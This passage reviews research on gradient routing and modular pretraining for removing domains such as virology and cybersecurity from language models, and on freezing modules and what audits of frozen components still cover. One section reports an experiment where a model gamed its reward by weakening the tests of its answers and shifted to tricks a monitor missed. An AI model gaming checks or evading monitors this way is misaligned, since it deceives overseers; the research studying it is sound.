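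where the sum covers every value w that depends directly on v. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on one edge for all examples, that edge has a stop-gradient. The weights don't affect the forward pass.

Cloud and colleagues put these weights on activations, the values that pass between layers. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compute all gradients as usual and then set the gradients of the protected parameters to zero. This disturbs training less, because blocking an activation also changes the gradients of earlier layers.

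### One training step with two modules

An example network adds the outputs of a shared core and a small auxiliary module. Each input has a general feature g and a feature d from a restricted domain. The core outputs c₁g + c₂d and the module outputs ud. Ordinary examples have g = 1, d = 0 and a correct answer of 2. Restricted examples have g = 0, d = 1 and a correct answer of 6. All parameters start at 0, the loss is squared error, and the step size is 0.1.

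On an ordinary example the network outputs 0. The gradient for c₁ is 2(0 − 2) = −4, so c₁ rises to 0.4. The other two parameters get no gradient because d = 0. On a restricted example the network again outputs 0, and the gradient is 2(0 − 6) = −12 for both c₂ and u. The mask multiplies the core's gradient by 0 and the module's by 1, so c₂ stays at 0 and u rises to 1.2.

Training ends with c₁ = 2, c₂ = 0 and u = 6. If someone then deletes the module, the core still gives the right answer on ordinary examples and outputs 0 on restricted ones. Without the mask, c₂ and u would each have risen to 3. The full network would be just as accurate, but the core would still output half of the restricted answer after the deletion.

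### How GRAM adds modules to a language model

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) is a way to build one language model whose capabilities differ between users. For example, a vetted biosecurity laboratory might get advanced virology capabilities while other users don't. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compare GRAM mainly with data filtering, which trains a separate model for each set of permitted subjects and leaves out documents on all other subjects.

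Each layer of a standard language model contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes one token at a time. GRAM adds a small extra MLP for each restricted domain and sums the outputs:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

E₁ is the core MLP, which is always on (m₁ = 1). During training, each of the other switches is set to 0 or 1 according to the data's label, so there is no learned router like the one in a mixture of experts.

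On a batch from a restricted domain, the core and that domain's module both run. The module is always updated, but the core and the other shared parameters are updated only with a set probability, called the auxiliary spread. On an ordinary batch, the core runs and is updated, and sometimes a randomly chosen module runs with it. This helps the core work well with or without a module.

### Removing dual-use knowledge from an 800-million-parameter model

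Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a private codebase. The auxiliary spread was 0.5.

They scored models by compute ratio. They measured a model's loss on some type of text and found the point in training at which an ordinary model, trained on all the data, reached the same loss. A ratio of 0.5 means the model is as good as the ordinary one was halfway through its training. The table shows averages over five configurations, one that keeps no domain and four that keep one domain each. For the last column, they fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed domain to see how much of the capability came back.

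| Method | General text | Kept domain | Removed domains | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM's performance gap on general text is about −0.04, as if the model had lost 4% of its training, and the uncertainty is about as large. GRAM removed the domains almost as thoroughly as filtering did, with one training run instead of five. Its lead over filtering on kept domains is harder to interpret, because its training sampled the domain documents at three or four times their natural share. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be maximally uncertain about the unwanted subject, had the lowest score on removed domains, but fine-tuning restored most of the capability.

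The scores behind the 0.54 average vary widely by domain. With only the virology module on, Roland and colleagues measured 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Most of the remaining cybersecurity ability probably comes from general text, because the LoRA model still scored 0.72 with only its virology adapter on, even though its core never saw the cybersecurity documents. Deleting a module can't remove what a model can learn from the rest of its data.

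### GRAM and LoRA

A LoRA adapter is a pair of small matrices that adjusts the output of an existing layer. In this comparison, the core trained on general text alone and was then frozen while each adapter trained on one domain. Roland and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters in GRAM's training procedure and small MLPs in the frozen-core procedure, and found that the shape of the module made little difference and the procedure mattered more.

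The two methods differed most when several modules were on at once. With all four on, GRAM scored 0.95 on virology, compared with 0.98 with only the virology module on, while the LoRA model fell from 0.95 to 0.78. GRAM's score on general text also dropped, from 0.96 to 0.90, but LoRA's dropped much further, to 0.76. Roland and colleagues don't yet have a clear explanation for GRAM's advantage when modules are combined.

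### Larger models and compute-normalised scores

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and trained larger models on more data. This table shows the configuration that keeps virology and removes the other three domains.

| Parameters | General text, GRAM | Removed, GRAM | Removed, filtering | Fine-tuned, GRAM | Fine-tuned, filtering |
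|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 800 million | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 5 billion | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stays close to filtering at every size. The fine-tuned scores fall partly because the test used the same amount of text for every model, which made it weaker relative to training as the models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM also scored 1.51 on virology. Roland and colleagues attribute this to changing how they accumulated gradients without reducing how often they sampled domain data to match.

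Roland and colleagues also caution that these figures are compute-normalised, and that in absolute terms the bigger models are still better at the removed capabilities. The largest run used about 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest, measured as parameters times tokens, so a ratio of 0.42 puts the largest model level with an ordinary model trained with over 4,000 times the computation of the entire smallest run. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a dangerous task needs the absolute level, which these ratios don't give.

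### Capability that spreads to the core

Raising the auxiliary spread improves performance but weakens isolation. In the two-module example, a spread of 0.5 gives c₂ half as many updates as u, so c₂ ends near 2 and u near 4, and a third of the restricted answer survives deletion. Roland and colleagues varied the spread from 0 to 1 in a small model trained on children's stories. The general score rose from 0.90 to 0.97 and the score on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but the score on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. After fine-tuning, the score on removed topics reached 0.97 at a spread of 1, so deleting a module achieved very little.

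Missing labels also let the core learn the restricted capability. Suppose half of the restricted examples in the two-module network have no label. Filtering discards the labelled half and trains the core on the rest, so the core learns the whole capability and c₂ reaches 6. With gradient routing, unlabelled examples run through and train both modules, while labelled ones train only u. The parameters again end near c₂ = 2 and u = 4. The core learns less than under filtering because u already supplies part of the answer, leaving a smaller error to correct.

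Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It requires the module to run on unlabelled data. They also tested DEMix, an older design that runs only one expert per layer on each example. Deleting DEMix's restricted expert removed the subject only when every example had a label.

In a 400-million-parameter model with half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed domains, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Fine-tuning narrowed the difference, to 0.76 for GRAM against 0.85 for filtering. Shilov and colleagues measured the spread of unlabeled data into shared parameters more directly, in a 64-million-parameter bilingual model from which they wanted to remove Spanish. When 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, the shared parameters learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. This fraction fell as models grew from 8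 million to 64 million parameters.

These tests removed labels at random, but a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of examples. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in reinforcement learning in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. An 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the code that tested its answer, so it could earn reward by weakening the test. A monitor caught only one trick, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using that trick but removed a rule from the test in about 26% of its answers.

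Ward and colleagues then left the reward alone and let flagged answers train only a disposable module. Before they deleted the module, the model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of answers. After they deleted it, cheating of every kind was close to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. With the same modules but no mask, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers. The undetectable tricks did not become common during masked training, so this experiment is good evidence that the mask does not push a model towards hidden cheating, but weaker evidence that the module would absorb cheating the monitor misses. In six toy environments with a much smaller model, catching some forms of cheating was enough to suppress the others, although there they also penalised flagged answers from the version without the disposable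 module.

### Deleting a module as a test

A drop in performance after deletion does not by itself show that a capability was in the deleted part. Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model that routed 20 virology-related words to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Virology text was the worse affected only after brief retraining, when its loss was 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher for ordinary text. The retraining used only two virology documents, so it was a weak attempt to recover the capability.

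Shilov and colleagues ran a more demanding test, removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They counted the fine-tuning steps each version needed to match an unrestricted model on biology. Each step used about 260,000 biology tokens.

| Version | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 |
| Filter for biology articles | 325 |
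| Gradient masking | 350 |
| Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |

Masking slowed relearning about as much as strict filtering did, while the model kept some of the medical and chemical knowledge that strict filtering removed. It required 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Someone with enough biology text can still restore the capability, as they could in a filtered model. Shilov and colleagues also expect that an attacker could supply the missing information in a prompt.

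### What an auditor can check

In *Selective modularity*, Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud (2025) argue for gradient routing as a research programme. If a capability sits in a known region, researchers have less of the network to search when they try to understand it, and they can delete the region and test the result before deployment. Imperfect labels can also guide where learning happens without entering the training objective, so the model isn't rewarded for evading them. Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud suggest removing different capabilities from different agents in a larger system, which would support informal guarantees about what information passes between the agents. This proposal fits Drexler's argument for bounded services.

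Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud also doubt parts of their own programme. They think controlling a network's internals is cruder than training its behaviour, and that useful structure may reduce performance too much or not help safety. Some capabilities may be too entangled to separate. They question the relearning test because fine-tuning might create a capability that was not there before.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue that giving each source its own parameters scales badly and stops the model from learning jointly across sources. They instead use shared neurons that learn from all sources, plus a common pool from which each source activates its own pseudo-random subset. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way, treating each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as separately removable. The joint-learning objection applies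 less to GRAM, whose core also learns from restricted data, but Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on at most 20 topics.

None of these methods makes the signal between modules readable. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, an encoder compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilt the images from it. A gradient mask, together with a penalty on large values, confined information about digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could not rebuild 0–4. An auditor therefore knows which digits each half describes, but the training does not determine what any single number means.

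GRAM's modules likewise add their outputs to the core's activations in whatever form training produced. An auditor can switch off the virology module and measure which abilities the model loses, but cannot tell from the module's output what the module contributes to a particular answer.

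## Freezing some components and training the rest

If an auditor has already tested a module, freezing it keeps the tested version in the system while developers train the modules around it. A stop-gradient alone doesn't guarantee this, since other losses can still change the module.

Gradients can still pass through a frozen module. If developers freeze module B, the training software computes how module A's output affects the final loss by backpropagating through B's fixed parameters. It then updates A but not B, so B acts as a fixed part of A's loss function.

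It therefore matters which side of the interface is frozen. A frozen transcriber writes the same transcript for a given recording, however the interpreter changes. If only the interpreter is frozen, it still turns a given transcript into the same command, but the transcriber can learn to write whatever that interpreter handles best. In the two-module example, training with b fixed at 2.5 similarly moved a from 2, its correct value, to 2.4.

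### A trained connector between frozen models

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, enabled a 7-billion-parameter language model to take images as input without changing its parameters. They trained an image encoder that turns a picture into two vectors the same size as the model's word vectors. The language model processes these as if they were the first two words of a text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the picture's caption, and its gradient passes through the frozen model into the encoder.

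The system was trained on about three million captioned images and then tested on questions about pictures, with either zero or four worked examples in the prompt.

| Version | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen | 29.5% | 38.2% |
| Language model fine-tuned | 24.0% | 29.2% |
| Language model frozen, images blacked out | 26.2% | 33.3% |

Freezing raised the score by 5.5 points without examples and by 9 points with four. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of captioned data compared with the text the model had learned from. The last row supports their explanation, because a frozen model that couldn't see the picture did better than a fine-tuned one that could, so fine-tuning must have damaged the model's general ability to answer questions. This result also means that most of the frozen system's score came from guessing from the question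 alone.

*Flamingo* (2022) tested instead unfreezing the language model and continuing to train it on its original text so that it wouldn't forget. Two versions, one starting from the pretrained model and the other from random parameters, both scored worse than the frozen one. The largest Flamingo model has 80 billion parameters, almost 90% of which are frozen.

*BLIP-2* (2023) froze the image encoder as well and trained only a small connector network between the two models. Of the systems compared, it had the fewest trainable parameters and the best results on tasks it had not been trained for. The design works with several kinds of language model, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, so developers can choose a different language model and train only the connector. But the connector's vectors are no easier to interpret than the signals in other joint training, because nothing in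 the loss requires these vectors to match actual words.

Freezing both the encoder and the language model also makes it easier to compare encoders. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) attaches each image encoder to a frozen language model through a small trained bridge, so differences in accuracy come from the encoder and its bridge. Repeating the test with a second language model shows whether the results depend on the first.

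### When a frozen encoder costs accuracy

Recent comparisons mostly favour training the image encoder, and the differences are largest in robotics. *VLM4VLA* (2026) turned three image-and-language models into robot controllers, which scored between 47 and 55 on Simpler, a simulated benchmark, when the encoder was trained and between 13 and 26 when it was frozen. Freezing the word vectors instead made no noticeable difference. The likely reason is that the encoders had learned from images unlike the scenes a robot sees. That explanation also fits Physical Intelligence's result, in which a robot with its whole backbone frozen scored 0% on folding shirts. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) also found that a proxy for robot success was 38–49% lower with a frozen encoder.

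Outside robotics, the results are less uniform. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which describes a model for searching across text, images and sound, found that training an already strong image encoder greatly improved results on image tasks. In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026), training the encoder was better overall, but freezing it was marginally better on a few benchmarks. *Better Together* (2025) used a text encoder to help train an image classifier, and the frozen version scored slightly higher, with 84.9% against 84.2% on car models and 66.7% against 65.8% on scenes.

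These results are compatible with those of Tsimpoukelli and colleagues, whose language model already had the skill the task needed and who had little new data to train it on. A robot's image encoder, by contrast, has to process a kind of picture it has rarely seen, so freezing it preserves a skill that doesn't quite suit the task.

### Retrievers and generators

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever finds documents relevant to a question and a generator, usually a large language model, writes an answer from them. The documents are the interface between the two.

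*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) kept the generator frozen and trained the retriever to find documents that helped the generator predict text. Adding the trained retriever improved GPT-3's language modelling by 6.3%. *RA-DIT* (2023) tuned the two modules separately, training the generator to use retrieved text and ignore distracting passages, and the retriever to find text that helped the generator. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) trained the two together and answered over 42% of a set of real search questions correctly after only 64 examples. RA-DIT's results were competitive with those of Atlas, but the two used different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training.

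*A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison with two retrievers, two generators and two question sets. The table gives averages over the four pairings. "Answers" is the percentage that exactly match the reference answer, and "recall" measures how well the retriever's top five documents cover the relevant ones.

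| Modules tuned | HotPotQA answers | HotPotQA recall | PopQA answers | PopQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.3 | 19.1 | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Retriever only | 11.1 | 21.4 | 18.2 | 30.8 |
| Generator only | 28.4 | 19.1 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| Both, separately | 29.3 | 21.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 |
| Both, jointly | 29.5 | 24.3 | 41.6 | 33.1 |

Separate tuning scores only 0.2 points lower on HotPotQA and 1.0 lower on PopQA, and takes about half as long, but it requires labels marking which documents are relevant. Freezing the retriever lowers the score by 1.1 points on HotPotQA and 9.5 on PopQA. Freezing the generator lowers it by 18 to 23 points, though part of that loss is probably due to wording, since an untuned generator may give the right answer in a longer sentence.

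Joint training also improved recall, by more than training on labels did, so here training on the final answer made the retriever better at its role. Lawton and colleagues suspect that larger batches would have helped the label-trained retriever. Retrieval can also improve while answers get worse. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) reports that on two datasets, one end-to-end method produced a better retriever but worse answers than another.

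### Agents with one trained module

Newer systems search several times before they answer. In one of them, s3, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, train only the searcher, a 7-billion-parameter language model that writes queries, selects useful documents and decides when to stop. A frozen generator answers from the selected documents. The searcher's reward is

reward = Acc( G(Q, D_s3) ) − Acc( G(Q, D_RAG) ),

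where G is the generator, Q the question, D_s3 the searcher's documents and D_RAG the top documents from a single search with the original question. Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The searcher earns nothing for a question that the generator could have answered after a plain search.

The natural comparison is Search-R1, which trains one model end to end to both search and answer. All three rows below are for 7-billion-parameter models and show averages over six question sets.

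| System | Judged correct | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, trained end to end | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| Search-R1's documents, frozen generator | 54.0% | 17.3% |
| s3's documents, frozen generator | 56.1% | 17.7% |

The performance gap is +3.4 points on the first measure and −25.9 on exact match. The first measure accepts any answer that contains the right one, with a language model judging doubtful cases. Jiang and colleagues found that it agreed with human judgement on 96.4% of samples, compared with 15.8% for exact match. Freezing the generator therefore probably didn't make the answers worse for human readers, but it made them much worse for a program that needs a bare name or date.

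The s3 searcher also keeps its advantage when the generator is swapped. It was trained with a 14-billion-parameter generator, and its documents improved on plain retrieval by 7.0 points with that generator, 7.6 with a smaller one and 7.8 with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from another company. If the searcher had learned to exploit quirks of its training generator, the gain should have been smaller with the others. The interface probably helps, because the searcher can choose documents but cannot rewrite them.

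AgentFlow, a system by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, has four modules. A planner chooses the next sub-goal and a tool, an executor runs the tool, a verifier decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and a generator writes the answer. All four start as the same 7-billion-parameter model, and only the planner learns. It makes several attempts at each question, and every decision in an attempt gets the same score,

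A = (R − mean R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the attempts.

Training the small planner while keeping the other modules frozen raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 38.5% to 55.7%. Using the much larger GPT-4o as the planner, without training, added only 5.8 points. Training the small planner to imitate GPT-4o's plans lowered accuracy by 19 points, so the gain depended on training it in use with the actual frozen modules. Li and colleagues did not train all four modules jointly, so the performance gap between joint training and training only the planner is unknown.

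Teams that did make this comparison generally found that joint training scored higher. In *JADE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner and its executors together. The system's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 58.2 on two sets of questions, compared with 41.1 with frozen executors of the same size and 56.8 with GPT-4o as the frozen executor. These figures may overstate how much freezing hurts performance, because wording also affects F1 and the GPT-4o executors worked with a planner that had not trained alongside them. JADE's planner and executors also share one set of parameters, so nobody can freeze one role while the others learn.

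*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) likewise found that training a main agent and its sub-agent together beat training the main agent alone, which beat a single agent with all the tools. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a query writer, a document selector and a generator, and found that leaving any one of them out of training lowered the final score. The drop was smallest for the selector, apparently because the generator learned to ignore bad documents itself.

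The largest gap comes from a path-planning task in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), where two small agents solved 16% of problems together when trained separately and 96% when trained jointly. The most common arrangement is still to train an orchestrator around frozen sub-agents, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). This takes the least compute and avoids the instability of several modules changing at once.

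### A frozen part as a shared anchor

Freezing can also let separate organisations build parts of one model without sharing their data. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), all data owners start from the same public model with 7 billion parameters. Each trains a new expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data, alongside a frozen copy of the public model's expert. The experts are then combined into a single mixture-of-experts model. With eight experts, it has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time.

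A common frozen part, or anchor, helps make separately trained modules interchangeable. In the two-module example, any a and b whose product is 6 give the correct output. One organisation that trains both might end at a = b = 2.449, and another at a = 2.77 and b = 2.16. Each system is correct, but combining the first organisation's a with the second's b gives 5.29x instead of 6x. If both organisations must keep b frozen at 3, each has to learn a = 2, so their modules are interchangeable. Similarly, FlexOlmo's experts all learn to produce outputs that work with the same fixed layers.

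FlexOlmo's version with four data sources averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks. That is 1.5 points above an ordinary mixture of experts trained jointly on pooled data with the same computation but half the data (46.3), and 3.7 points below one trained with twice the computation and all the data (51.5). Each expert trains with the public one as its anchor and never with the other owners' experts, so the combined model can activate groups of experts that were never trained together. FlexOlmo includes an optional stage that trains the router on substitute data.

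Freezing a component can also keep a system compatible with data it has already stored. Search systems store a vector for every document, and those vectors become useless if the model that produced them changes. *EmbeddingGemma 2* points out that adding image and sound encoders to a frozen text model avoids recomputing the stored vectors, although freezing seems to limit how well the model understands the new inputs. Lawton and colleagues likewise kept the document vectors fixed and trained only the model that encodes questions.

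### Unnatural queries to a fixed question-answering system

The main weakness of freezing a module is that it fixes the module's parameters but not its inputs. In an early and clear example, *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained BiDAF, a question-answering system, on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then froze it. In front of it they put an agent that rewrote each question and was rewarded for the quality of BiDAF's answer. They chose not to train the two together because they wanted an agent that could work with a system it did not control.

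The agent started as a paraphrasing model that wrote fairly normal questions. Given a clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi, it produced "Who influenced count wrote war?" After reinforcement learning, it produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018), found that 99.8% of the agent's rewrites began with "What is name", a phrase that never occurred in the original questions. The agent repeated informative words and sometimes invented words, such as "densey" for "dense", which BiDAF could still use because it processes words letter by letter.

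| Question sent to BiDAF | Answer quality (F1) | Paraphrase quality (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6 | – |
| Agent before reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 11.4 |
| Agent after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 8.6 |

Training raised answer quality by 5.8 points and lowered paraphrase quality, measured on a separate set of captions, by about a quarter. This is interface drift in which the receiving module is frozen. The signal is still a string of words, but no longer a question that a person would ask. The full system, which sends 20 rewrites and picks the best answer, reached 45.6. The untrained paraphraser with its own answer picker reached 42.9, so most of that further gain comes from having many tries.

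The drift may partly have been a return to the kind of text BiDAF was trained on. The dataset had already reduced every clue to keywords, such as "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". Fluent questions differed from this training data, which may be why the paraphraser initially did worse than the original clues. That doesn't explain the repeated words or the new opening phrase, which were absent or rare in the clues.

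The agent could also settle on sending the same meaningless question every time. This still earned some reward, because BiDAF has learned strong biases about what answers look like and can often predict the answer without a sensible question. Buck and colleagues usually prevented this with a term in the training objective that rewards variety. An agent trained against a frozen module is in effect searching for inputs that make the module produce rewarded outputs, so it will find the module's biases as well as its abilities.

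### What an audit of a frozen module still covers

An audit usually reports a failure rate, which depends on the module and on its inputs:

failure rate = Σ_s p(s) · e(s),

where p(s) is how often the module receives input s and e(s) is the probability that it fails on s. Freezing the module fixes e(s), but retraining its partner can change p(s). Suppose a module fails on 1% of ordinary queries and 30% of odd ones. If odd queries make up 1% of its inputs, it fails 1.3% of the time. If a retrained partner raises their share to half, it fails 15.5% of the time, with every parameter unchanged.

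The module will therefore respond to any query the auditor tested as it did before, as long as the settings are the same. Claims that hold for every possible input also remain true. For example, BiDAF can only answer with a passage copied from the documents it receives, so rewriting the question can't make it write anything else. Training the partner also doesn't add knowledge to the frozen module, although the partner can pass it new information or trigger abilities that the audit didn't.

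Averages such as a frozen component's accuracy or rate of harmful answers can change when retraining other components changes the inputs it receives. If retraining makes no input more than k times as common as it was in the audit, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. But there is no such limit for inputs the audit never included, like the queries that begin "What is name". In AgentFlow, training cut the planner's use of Google Search on medical questions from 66.2% of tool calls to 10.9% and raised its use of a Wikipedia search tool from zero to 59.8%. An audit that weighted each tool by its use before training would have given the Wikipedia tool no weight, even though it handled most calls afterward.

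The effect on a frozen module also depends on where the trained module sits in the system. If only the interpreter changes, the frozen transcriber still receives the same recordings, so its measured accuracy still holds. But the retrained interpreter may start to use information that leaks through the transcript, so any claim about what the transcript reveals to the rest of the system needs a new test. In a system that runs in a loop, like AgentFlow, a frozen module's measured accuracy may no longer hold, because each module's output can affect every other module's later inputs.

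All of this assumes that the frozen module is the one the auditor tested. BLIP-2 converted most of its frozen models to 16-bit numbers for training, and Jiang and colleagues used a 4-bit version of their 14-billion-parameter generator. Such copies usually behave much like the original but not identically, so an auditor should test the copy that will run. After a partner module is retrained, the auditor can log the inputs the partner now sends and measure the frozen module's failure rate on them.

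## Staged training and the order in which modules learn

Developers can also freeze a module for only part of training. Staged training usually starts with the newest module and ends with all modules learning together. Early gradients from a new module, such as a robot's action expert, are large and depend more on its random starting parameters than on any fault in the upstream modules. Training the new module first protects the others from these gradients.

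In the two-module example, joint training from a = 2 and b = 1, where A was correct and B untrained, left A's output 39% off. If the developer instead holds a at 2 until b reaches 2.8 and then trains both, the parameters settle near a = 2.09 and b = 2.87, which leaves A's output 5% off. If the first stage runs until b = 3, the error is zero and the joint stage changes nothing.

### How a new last layer distorts trained features

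Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a common case, in which developers add a new last layer, or head, to a pretrained network. In their simplified version both parts are linear. The pretrained part turns an input x into features Fx, and the head v combines them into the output f(x) = vᵀFx. For one training example with correct answer y, the gradient for F is

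∂(f(x) − y)²/∂F = 2 (f(x) − y) v xᵀ.

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, so training the whole network changes the features F only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The head, however, applies to all directions. With small steps, gradient descent also keeps vvᵀ − FFᵀ constant, so the head can't change much unless the features do too. If the head stays far from its ideal value, it gives wrong answers in the directions where the features never changed. If it gets close, the features in the training directions must have changed a lot, and the answers there are wrong.

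Kumar and colleagues prove that some error on unfamiliar inputs remains throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. The proof assumes that the pretrained features are good and that the unfamiliar inputs contain directions missing from the training data.

For example, let F = (1, 1) and let the correct answer be 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the ideal head is 2. In the training data x₂ is always 0, and the head starts at 0. Full fine-tuning ends with a head of 1.25 and F = (1.60, 1). The output then has the correct coefficient for x₁, because 1.25 × 1.60 = 2, but its coefficient for x₂ is 1.25 instead of 2. Training only the head brings it to 2, which makes both coefficients correct. Training the whole network after that changes no weights, because the error is already zero.

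This suggests training the head first and the whole network second. Kumar and colleagues prove that this two-step method leaves no error on unfamiliar inputs if the pretrained features are perfect. They couldn't prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features, so they tested image classifiers on ten datasets that differ from the training data. They trained one classifier on sketches and tested it on photographs and paintings. They trained another on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe.

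| Training | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The first and last methods score almost the same on familiar data but differ by nearly ten points on unfamiliar data. Full fine-tuning beat head-only training on just two of the ten unfamiliar datasets, both close copies of the training data.

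Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. Training the head first reduced these averages to 0.0011 and 0.0009. The theory attributes the lost accuracy to a mismatch between features that move and features that don't. But full fine-tuning moved the features nearly as far for unfamiliar images as for familiar ones, so the mismatch may not fully explain the loss.

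The protection can also be temporary. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that has to learn one feature its pretraining lacked. A head trained on the old features alone gives them the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. Once the whole network trains, those weights have to change, and the features shift with them. In a simulation with 20 old features and one new one, training the head first delayed the distortion, but it still ended up about as large as under full fine-tuning.

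Using a much lower learning rate for the inner layer also kept the old features almost intact, as did penalizing changes to its weights. Both methods needed many more passes through the data. The simulation favors them because the old features remain exactly right for the new task. Boursier and Flammarion point out that the penalty could hinder learning if those features needed small changes.

Real pretrained networks probably fall between these two analyses. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studied federated learning, where many users each adapt a shared model to their own data. It found that training the head first distorted features less than full fine-tuning and kept accuracy across all users more stable.

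### Training the connector first

Developers of image-language models commonly first freeze the image encoder and the language model and train only the connector between them on captioned images. They then train the whole model on questions and instructions. One earlier study found that skipping the connector stage did no harm, while another found that more data for it helped. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) followed up on these results and found that 10–20% of the usual 558,000 captioned images gave most of the stage's benefit.

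They then replaced the stage with a calculation that uses no captions. The connector's first layer turns an image feature x into

V_t diag(σ_t/σ_s) V_sᵀ (x − μ_s) + μ_t,

where μ_s and μ_t are the averages of the image features and the language model's word vectors, the columns of V_s and V_t are the 512 directions in which each varies most, and σ_s and σ_t are the spreads along those directions. The formula matches the direction of greatest variation in images to the direction of greatest variation in words, whatever either direction means. After the joint stage, models that started from this connector beat the standard recipe in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, and averaged 98% of its score in the other four. They were weakest at reading text in images.

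That calculation doesn't link a picture of a dog to the word "dog", so these models must have learned nearly all of the meaning of the connector's signal during the joint stage. This is an inference from final scores, but it suggests that the connector stage mainly puts image features in a range the language model can process. It doesn't establish a shared meaning that later training could preserve.

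Most recent recipes keep the stage that trains only the connector, and some add other stages. *GroundAnything* (2026), which describes a model for locating objects in images, trains the connector alone and then unfreezes everything, with plain text mixed into the data. *Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds two stages between training the connector and unfreezing everything, one of which unfreezes only the last block of the image encoder.

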